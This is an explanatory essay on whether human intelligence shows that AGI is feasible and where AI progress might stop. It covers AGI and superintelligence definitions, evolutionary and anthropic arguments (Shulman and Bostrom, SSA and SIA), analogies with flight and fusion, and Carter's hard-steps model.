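# Human-level intelligence as a guide to how hard AGI is to build and where AI progress might stop

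## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people can do. Nobody knows how hard such a system is to build, or at what level of ability machines will stop improving. Human intelligence is the only well-studied case of general intelligence, so researchers use it as an anchor, meaning a known quantity from which they estimate an unknown one.

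People draw three conclusions from the existence of human intelligence. The first is that a thinking machine is possible, because brains are physical objects and they think. The second is that AGI should not be extremely hard to build, because natural selection produced brains without a designer, and a brain is small and runs on little power. The third concerns where progress will end. Some people conclude that machines will go well past the human level, and others that they will stall near it. Writers often fail to separate these conclusions, although none follows from the one before.

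An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to a case of it, but it doesn't show how hard that thing is to build. The sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years, yet no fusion power station supplies a grid. The physicist David Deutsch sees AGI this way. An essay from the Long Now Foundation reports his view that brains are computational, but that engineers will fail to program general intelligence until someone has a theory of how it works.

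How easy a system is to build also doesn't determine where progress ends. A student can write a perfect noughts-and-crosses program in an afternoon, but it will never beat a careful ten-year-old, because correct play on both sides always ends in a draw. Logic sets a ceiling in this game, a level of capability that nothing can pass. Chess programs are also easy to write now, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, point out that it is not particularly hard to make one far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player ever. Unlike noughts and crosses, chess had headroom, meaning distance between the best human performance and the best possible one.

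### AGI and superintelligence

Authors variously define AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work, one that matches an educated adult, or one that picks up new skills efficiently. The most useful definitions for asking where AI progress might stop come from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026). It defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single person, or more concretely, one that reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

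Their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far higher. An ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, a group comparable to a whole research field or a large corporation, working for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. It does so on virtually all tasks, and perhaps ten times faster. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in only one domain.

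The 2010 date closes a loophole. Better tools make people more capable, and people free to use any tool could match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes almost no difference to the result. They set this test aside, partly because it could be much harder to meet if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities.

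These definitions of AGI and ASI are far apart. A system at expert level in everything, and no better than expert in anything, would be more than an AGI and much less than an ASI. Machines could therefore surpass the median adult, or even the expert, without ever reaching superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's older definition of superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. It compares machines with humans rather than organisations, so a forecaster who uses it may announce superintelligence before the DeepMind group's definition is met.

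### A scale that does not start from people

An IQ score ranks a person against other people. That works badly for machines, some of which may differ from each other by orders of magnitude, and it makes the human population the measure of everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed an absolute score instead. Informally, it is the average reward that an agent collects over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more:

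Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment that gives rewards, and the sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

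IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low on this scale because it gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in the others. A crude learning program that merely keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it gets a little reward in almost every environment. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable opponent, but Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it.

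Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the ground for the formula. The length of a program also depends on the machine that runs it, and a different choice of reference machine can reverse which of two agents scores higher. No procedure computes K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that turning the score into a practical test is not straightforward.

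The definition's scale runs from agents that act at random up to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. The human level is some region in between, but nobody knows which. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain serves the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score very well compared with some learning algorithms. So nothing in the mathematics marks out the human level as a natural stopping place. But a continuous scale can still contain a stretch where each further step is far harder, and the definition doesn't show whether such a stretch begins just above the human level.

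### Why the human level is not a point

"Human level" means performance about equal to a person's on a stated set of tasks, but the definition is incomplete without specifying which person. On most tasks, ability varies widely between a beginner and the best living performer. It also depends on the person's tools. An accountant with a spreadsheet sets a different standard from the same accountant with a pencil, and the standard changes as tools improve. People also change their views of what counts as AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, has said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's systems AGI, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

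The choice of tasks also matters a great deal, because AI systems have a jagged profile, with ability far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to set a threshold despite this unevenness. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. The list has ten domains, each worth up to 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

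| Domain (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

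Both models are well behind the systems of late 2026, so their total scores now matter less than how the scores vary across domains. GPT-5 scored 29 of 30 points in knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but 8 of 30 in the three memory domains. It could not store anything new from one conversation to the next. Users compensate for this by giving the model very long inputs, and for its unreliable recall by attaching a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and refuse to count them as the missing ability. That choice is defensible, but a person with a notebook can also manage with a worse memory, so the question of which tools to permit applies to the machine as much as to the human.

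The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. The framework's designers acknowledge that equal weighting is one option among many, and they warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that the total doesn't show. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the same theory but treats general intelligence as sufficient ability in every domain, so strength in one cannot simply make up for a weakness in another. If the ten scores are combined using a geometric mean (the tenth root of their product), GPT-5's single zero lowers its total from 57 to 0.

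The reference person for a score of 100 is highly proficient in all ten domains, unlike the typical graduate. This is a more demanding standard than the DeepMind group's median human on most tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, argues that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Even when both sides compare machines with people, whether current AI counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on the standard they use. Early in 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI already has general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they hold that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for language models. *Definitional alignment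 before capability alignment* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the 2025 models because it requires them to match a well-educated adult across the full range of abilities, and their abilities are uneven. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to Chen and his colleagues, adds that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI" in their argument.

A jagged profile also means that machines won't reach human level in every ability at once. By the time a system's weakest ability reaches the human median, its strongest abilities will have been superhuman for years. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first AGI.

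### Is human intelligence general?

In late 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that the term stands for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at length.

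LeCun gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory and speed to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis found it more remarkable that people invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and that such an architecture can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

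Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues replied, in the paper that also discusses Carlsen, that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they do not think obvious, real people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. LeCun has noted elsewhere that with a million on-off inputs there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways of sorting the possible images into two classes, and that the visual cortex can compute almost none of them.

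Both arguments prove less than they seem to. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, so that property alone cannot be what makes brains impressive. Nearly all of the functions in LeCun's count are patternless, useless and impossible for any learner to learn, and they would have almost no weight on the Legg-Hutter scale. Still, if human ability is a particular set of skills that evolution favoured, then the brain proves that this set is possible, and it gives less support to estimates of how hard "general" intelligence is to build. Neither argument makes the human level a ceiling, and LeCun's view implies plenty of room above it, since a specialised creature does many tasks badly or not at all.

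They even agree on part of the outlook. At Davos in January 2026, both said that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" AGI, so he disagrees with Chen and his colleagues. LeCun and his colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with specialised systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important. Deutsch expects no AGI without a theory of general intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near the human level is unlikely, at least for AI systems working in large collectives. They expect the eventual limit to come from diminishing returns to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom they cite, suspects that people form deep abstractions because they can communicate only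 slowly, and that machines with fast input and output may never acquire the same capacity. Others expect systems that learn from human writing to level off near the ability of the people who wrote it.

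## The argument that a working brain shows the task is feasible

An existence proof bears on difficulty only when combined with a further premise. This is usually that engineers can do whatever natural selection has done, and much faster, because they can plan ahead, unlike natural selection. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) argued for this in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* by comparing intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects flew long before people did, but aircraft far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successful one. Moravec expected the same of intelligence "in short order".

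Moravec also thought that intelligence had evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a hydra, with a primitive nerve net, yet Jacques Cousteau's film crew recorded an octopus working out how to uncork a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. Moravec inferred that intelligence may be easier to construct than people assume. He thought AI lacked computing power, and he compared the problem to aircraft design. An aircraft whose engine is too weak for its weight is "heartbreakingly difficult" to design, but with enough power almost any shape will fly. He estimated that the computers of his day were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, and that the gap could close within a decade.

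A later version of the argument, in Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), replaces "in short order" with a time span like that of other technological achievements. It also makes explicit the premise that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is not "an impossibly difficult task", and that if our technology cannot build a thing, we shouldn't expect to find it in nature. This is false if it refers to the technology of 1978, since nobody could build a housefly then. It may well be true of whatever technology people will eventually have, but it doesn't indicate how long they will need.

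Moravec got a sceptical reply within three weeks. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a short note filed under the initials of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy shared the general optimism, but he saw no guarantee that the field's existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He flatly denied Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. By Moravec's own figures, a 1976 computer needed about 160,000 seconds, or two days, to process one picture as fully as the human visual system does, so anyone who knew the method could have run it over a weekend and shown the result. The lack of any such demonstration suggests that researchers lacked knowledge as well as speed. The economist Robin Hanson later made a similar objection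 in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), arguing that where a field lacks knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect its progress to track processor speed.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and nonmiraculously.
2. If evolution produced it in that way, then we can produce AI before long.

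Chalmers concludes that AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human, will exist "before long" unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops people from building it. By "before long" he means within centuries, so his claim is much weaker than Moravec's. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat over one half, and he conceded that every route to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult.

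The word "nonmiraculously" rules out extraordinary luck as well as divine help. This makes the second premise easier to accept and the first harder, because someone who thinks the human brain was a fluke can reject the first. Our existence doesn't prove that person wrong, since nobody would be around to ask the question on planets where the fluke never happened.

### The missing premise about engineers

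Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the inference into smaller steps. They call it the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution managed this, the task was "non-hard" for it.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, engineers won't find it extremely difficult to build a machine that matches human intelligence.
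4. If they won't find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. So engineers will build such a machine before too long.

"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In the opposite case, evolution needs so much luck that perhaps one in 10^1000 planets with life succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence and are willing to grant that people will soon do what isn't extremely difficult, but they doubt the two steps in between.

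The argument assumes that engineers will do better than evolution because they can plan ahead. This assumption is easy to overlook, since it sounds like common sense. But evolution had an entire planet to experiment on and hundreds of millions of years after the first nervous systems appeared. Whether foresight outweighs those advantages depends on how good engineers are at this kind of problem, and we can't learn that from the history of life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that optimism about AI researchers needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument.

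Too much optimism about engineers causes a different problem by making the evolutionary premise unnecessary, or "otiose", as Shulman and Bostrom put it. If engineers will soon solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search, they will build AGI whether or not brains were easy to evolve.

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster thinks human intelligence was equally likely to have been easy or hard to evolve. She gives engineers a 70% chance of building AGI this century if it was easy and 20% if it was hard, so her overall forecast is 45%. Proof that it was easy would raise her forecast to 70%. A strong optimist about engineers might use 95% and 90% instead, and the same proof would raise his forecast only from 92.5% to 95%. A strong pessimist, using 5% and 2%, would go from 3.5% to 5%. Evidence about evolution therefore makes a large difference only to people with moderate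 confidence in engineers, and they need a reason for that confidence too.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider a version of the argument in which engineers run artificial evolution on fast computers. This version requires less insight from the engineers and depends instead on having enough computing power. For the original version, the most obvious outside evidence is how well engineers have done at building other things that nature made first.

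### Birds, the Sun and living cells

Flight is the most encouraging case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who works on AI forecasting, had an assistant collect the power-to-weight ratios of historical engines for the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. The ratios improved over time, and people achieved powered flight at about the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engine progress determined the decade of the first powered flight, and that the Wright brothers' insights only determined who made it. He guessed the pattern before seeing the data, which counts in favour of his conclusion. But he already knew when and how people had learned to fly, whereas AGI hasn't been invented yet, so nobody can check which variable mattered.

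Fusion went very differently. Physicists worked out how the Sun shines in the 1930s, and weapons designers set off a fusion explosion in 1952, but a controlled reaction that yields useful power has proved much harder. According to APS (2024), an American Physical Society publication, a British machine called ZETA caused a media frenzy in 1958, and physicists still cannot reliably predict how the hot gas in future reactors will behave. The Debrief reports that the first reaction with a net energy gain came in 2022, though the gain counted only the laser energy that reached the fuel. The Lyncean Group's *The Fork in the Road to Electric Power From Fusion* reports that the international ITER project describes its giant reactor as the last experimental step in proving that fusion is feasible as a large-scale source of energy.

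The main reason for the difference is that engineers cannot copy the Sun's method. The Sun's own gravity holds its fuel together, which takes a star's worth of mass. A reactor has to confine its fuel some other way, for instance with magnets. This fuel is a gas about a millionth as dense as air, and it cools and picks up impurities if it touches a wall, according to the journal Inference. In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), Moravec was asked whether human-level AI would always be decades away, like fusion power. He said that fusion seemed only ten years away, but also that nobody has seen small-scale controlled fusion in nature, so it might be impossible for all anyone knows, whereas a brain is a few kilos of matter that runs on a few calories. This difference makes the brain a much better existence proof than the Sun.

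Small size isn't enough, though. A bacterium is far smaller than a brain and works at ordinary temperatures, and the first cells appeared billions of years before the first neurons. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a chemically synthesised genome into a bacterium, and the new genome took over the cell. But the existing living cell supplied the rest of the machinery. Building a cell that grows and divides entirely from non-living parts is far harder, and biologists have been working on it for decades. They have had less reason to hurry than the aircraft pioneers, because they can already modify natural cells to make insulin and other products.

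The cases differ in how much of the natural system engineers had to reproduce. Early aircraft needed to carry a person through the air. They didn't need to flap or land on branches, and a clumsy aircraft was still useful. But a fusion power station is useless if it consumes more energy than it produces, and a cell that does everything except copy its DNA will leave no descendants. Testing designs was also much cheaper for the Wrights, who could try out wings in a wind tunnel. The planners of SPARC, an American fusion reactor, budgeted $400 million in 2018 and aimed for net power in 2025. ChinaTalk's *China's Fusion Believers* reports that the cost has since risen to about $500 million and the date has slipped by two years.

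AI resembles flight in most of these respects. The brain is small, AI systems are useful even when imperfect, and researchers can test many ideas on small models before they pay for a large one. Computers, like engines, improved for reasons that had little to do with copying nature. But the resemblance is weaker if AGI must have every human ability at once, as the stricter definitions require, because one missing ability would then mean failure, as one missing part does in a cell. Three hand-picked cases are no basis for estimating how often engineers succeed, but they do show that a natural example is compatible with anything from a few decades of work to a problem that is still open.

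The comparison with flight also bears on where AI progress might stop. Aircraft fly much faster than birds and carry far more, so what evolution had achieved did not set the limit on speed or payload. But aircraft still use energy less efficiently than birds do. If AI follows the same pattern, machines could far surpass people in some abilities and remain worse in others.

### Does a complicated brain mean a hard problem?

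Sceptics often point to what brains have and artificial neural networks lack. Brains learn from few examples, grow some new neurons and reassign tasks after an injury, and neuroscientists don't fully understand how. Kokotajlo argues that such lists are almost no evidence that powerful AI is far off. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a human brain could do everything a brain does, evolution would still have produced the intricate brains we have. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would hardly fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer, for more learning, would give predators more chances, so built-in instincts are an advantage. Natural selection also acts on millions of animals in every generation anyway, so finding clever refinements takes few extra resources. Some of the brain's complexity may keep animals interested in reproducing without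 adding to their intelligence.

Kokotajlo's reasoning is sound, but it only removes an objection to rapid progress. If the brain is equally likely to be complicated whether AGI is easy or hard to build, its complexity is not evidence for either view. The positive case for rapid progress rests on the comparison with flight, which he calls "weak evidence".

He also says a better objection must show that powerful AI requires the missing property, and that researchers won't find a way to supply it soon after their networks are large enough and have trained for long enough. His example is learning from little data. A machine that runs a company or an army cannot make a million damaging mistakes before it becomes competent, so it may need to learn as efficiently as people do. Researchers had tried for decades to make machines learn this efficiently, and the trend suggested that somewhat larger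 networks would still fall short. Kokotajlo thought this was the right kind of argument but wasn't persuaded by it. One reader later cited EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned a set of Atari games to about the human level from two hours of play, as a sign that the obstacle was smaller than it looked. This is weak evidence, because playing Atari games is very different from running a company.

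Other readers objected to the comparison with flight. Some proposed fusion as a counterexample. Others pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while only one species has developed human-level intelligence, so intelligence may be the harder problem. Moravec's octopuses are a partial answer because they evolved intelligence separately, but they haven't reached the human level. Human-level intelligence may also be rare because few animals would gain enough from a human-sized brain to outweigh its drawbacks.

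Kokotajlo had also sketched a simple craft to show that raw power makes design easier. It had very strong engines and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. Readers explained that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and he conceded the point. The craft would have crashed despite its strong engines, because he was wrong about control. McCarthy had the same worry about computers in 1976. All of these objections concern how hard AGI is to build. They don't cast doubt on whether it is possible or imply that machines would stop improving at the human level.

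### If the brain is not a computer

A more radical objection is that brains do something no computer can do. This threatens the first conclusion, that a thinking machine is possible at all, but Chalmers also argues for that conclusion without appealing to evolution. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. This means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour. A successful emulation would be a human-level AI, and building it would require a very good description of a brain but no theory of intelligence. Chalmers notes that a more accurate emulation wouldn't be more intelligent, so this route provides no easy way past the human level, although engineers might run emulations faster or in large groups.

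The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, using Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that no machine can fully match a human mind. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of mechanical proof rules strong enough to cover basic arithmetic, one can construct a statement that is true exactly when the rules cannot prove it. If the rules could prove it, they would prove a falsehood, so a consistent set of rules never does, and the statement is true. Lucas held that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true but a machine that follows the rules cannot prove it, so the mathematician is not that machine.

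The standard reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and she can't check that for rules as complicated as a human mind. She can prove only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. People also contradict themselves, and the theorem doesn't apply to inconsistent rules. Even if Lucas were right, he would have shown only that machines are limited in mathematics. The standard for AGI is the median adult, who has never had to recognise a Gödel statement.

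The physicist Roger Penrose also used Gödel's theorem and proposed that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a device that exploits the same processes. Penrose's view, if correct, would not make artificial intelligence impossible, but it would rule out AGI on any ordinary computer and make the task much harder, because engineers would need physics that nobody has yet. Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus similarly. Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following symbolic rules, but his view leaves room for machines that work in some other way, such as artificial neural networks.

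In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach the sceptical conclusion without relying on Gödel. They argue that the brain is a complex system whose parts interact and change in ways that no mathematical model can capture well enough. Computers can only run mathematical models, so on their view no computer will ever have general intelligence. If they are right, brain emulation is also impossible.

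Their premise about modelling may well be true if the goal is to predict what a particular brain will do next. But meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a given day next year, and their simulations still produce realistic storms. An emulation likewise only needs to behave like a person, which is easier than matching one person's every thought. An AI system also doesn't have to model a brain at all, just as an aircraft doesn't have to model a bird. Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this objection and argued in an earlier paper that machine learning could not extend to human dialogue in its full generality. Language models have since become capable of long conversations on almost any subject. The phrase "full generality" leaves some room to defend the claim, but machine learning has got much further than their argument suggested.

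John Searle and Ned Block raised a different doubt, that a perfect imitation of human behaviour might have no understanding or mind behind it. That would matter a great deal for ethics, but it doesn't affect whether machines can reach AGI if AGI is defined by performance. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the possibility of non-biological intelligence as one of several philosophical disagreements that technical expertise alone cannot resolve. This is true of Searle's question, but less true of what machines can do, because people can test that.

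The existence proof would be undermined if a non-physical mind steered the brain and no machine could reproduce its influence, because the brain would then not be a purely physical system that thinks. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for this stronger form, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

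## What the evolutionary record can show

The evolutionary argument for AGI depends on human-level intelligence not being extremely hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth does not establish this, because observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet whether it arises on every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

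Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. The existence of sonar is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because people could have lived on a planet where no animal had it and noticed its absence. The existence of people may not be the same kind of evidence about intelligence, because nobody could notice that their planet had no observers.

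### Reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what you can learn from your own existence, and Shulman and Bostrom examine the two leading views. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, which might be all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds the principle that your existence is itself a reason to prefer hypotheses on which there are many observers.

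Suppose that a million planets have life, and a forecaster starts with even odds on whether intelligence arises on all of them or on one in 1,000. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she considers the probability that a random member of her reference class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. That probability is 100% on both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in her position if it were true. If civilisations are about equally large, there are 1,000 times as many such observers when intelligence is common, so the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of common intelligence.

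The choice between SSA and SIA matters for AI forecasts. If the easy and hard cases in the previous section's example correspond to common and rare intelligence, SSA leaves the forecaster's chance of AGI this century at 45%, while SIA raises it to almost 70%.

Shulman illustrates the appeal of SIA with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one random phone number if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should think tails far more likely. It is much less clear that existing at all resembles getting a call, because the people on the show's list exist however the coin lands, and most of them can notice that their phone didn't ring.

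SIA also leads to conclusions that few people can accept. Suppose strong independent evidence made the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. SIA also requires anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Evidence can still count against very easy evolution under SIA, because we find ourselves on a fairly old planet with no sign of aliens, and such observations would be less common if intelligence evolved very easily. SIA may therefore favour a moderate level of difficulty, but it almost rules out extreme difficulty before any fossil evidence is considered.

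The trouble with SSA is that its results depend on the reference class, and SSA alone doesn't determine which class is right. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God flips a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. If your reference class includes everyone God created, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails. If the class includes only people who have learned that they are in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument, which treats our early place among all the humans who will ever live as evidence that humanity will end fairly soon. Several philosophers have defended SIA as a way to avoid that argument.

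Neither rule is generally accepted. If SIA is right, the evolutionary premise is well supported almost regardless of what the fossil record shows, so the details of Earth's history matter mainly to people who reason by SSA.

### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), finding a trait on Earth is evidence about how often it evolves if observers could have existed without it. If you assign equal probability to echolocation evolving on 1% and on 100% of inhabited planets, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors, because our existence as observers guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own lineage.

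Several animal lineages on Earth evolved complex learning, memory and tool use separately from ours. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The ancestors of elephants split from ours about 100 million years ago, and some researchers consider elephants comparable to the great apes in tool use and number sense. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that complex learning, memory and tool use probably didn't require extraordinary luck once the wormlike ancestor existed, because such luck would be unlikely to occur several times on one planet.

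The ancestor itself may have been lucky, however. It already had neurons, and nervous systems of this kind evolved only once, so their origin could have been arbitrarily improbable. It may also have had a less visible advantage, such as an obscure gene that every clever animal shares and that intelligence depends on. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them rely on opsins, a family of proteins that the animals inherited from a common ancestor. The same events on Earth may also have helped several lineages. If mammals and birds could become clever only after an asteroid removed the large dinosaurs, then crows and elephants owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do, although this is harder to argue for octopuses.

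Shulman and Bostrom's other main caveat is that animal brains may work in ways that don't scale up. A crow might solve problems using mechanisms that no amount of further evolution would turn into human-level intelligence.

Two studies published in *Science* in February 2025 bear on this worry. Both examine the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which does much of the complex processing in birds and mammals. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025) compared brain cells from chickens, mice and reptiles in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*. They found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron, the cells that damp down activity, with the other animals. The excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, evolved differently in birds, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently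 from mammals*.

The other study, by Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, looked at sensory circuits. *Rethinking brain evolution* explains that the neurons in these circuits form at different places and times in bird and mammal embryos. This suggests that neither group inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. Yet the finished circuits are surprisingly similar, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025).

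This evidence makes it somewhat less likely that clever birds rely on a completely different mechanism. It is only partial, because reasoning involves more than sensory circuits and findings in chickens may not hold for crows. The shared inhibitory neurons are also an inherited component that could have made the rest easy to evolve.

The lack of a second species at the human level doesn't show that the last stretch is hard, because there are other explanations for it. *How hard is implementing intelligence?* points out that birds can't support large brains, dolphins have no limbs suited to tools and octopuses lack complex social groups. The essay's only non-ape example with all three advantages is the elephant, which is very intelligent. Humans may also have prevented competitors from appearing. If the first technological species on a planet usually takes over the niche and drives its closest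 relatives to extinction, most civilisations will find themselves alone even where intelligence evolves easily. So convergent evolution is decent evidence about how hard it is to get from worms to crows and elephants, but almost no evidence about how hard it is to get from apes to people.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took over 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which is the same order of magnitude as the lifetime of the Sun. Evolution and the burning of stars are very different processes, so the match seemed to need an explanation.

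Carter considered how long intelligence would take to evolve on average if planets stayed habitable forever. If the average were far shorter than a star's lifetime, most civilisations would find themselves on young planets, but ours isn't young. An average close to the Sun's lifetime would be a remarkable coincidence. Carter therefore concluded that the average is probably far longer, and that most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it must do so while the planet is habitable, so the observers there will see roughly what we see.

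His model attributes the delay to a few "hard steps", improbable events that had to happen in order, each with an average waiting time longer than the planet's habitable period. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, illustrates the consequences with locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about the attempts that succeed. In one success the times, from shortest to longest, were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks still opened faster than the rest, but the other three took such similar times that nobody could tell which was hardest. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would typically take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

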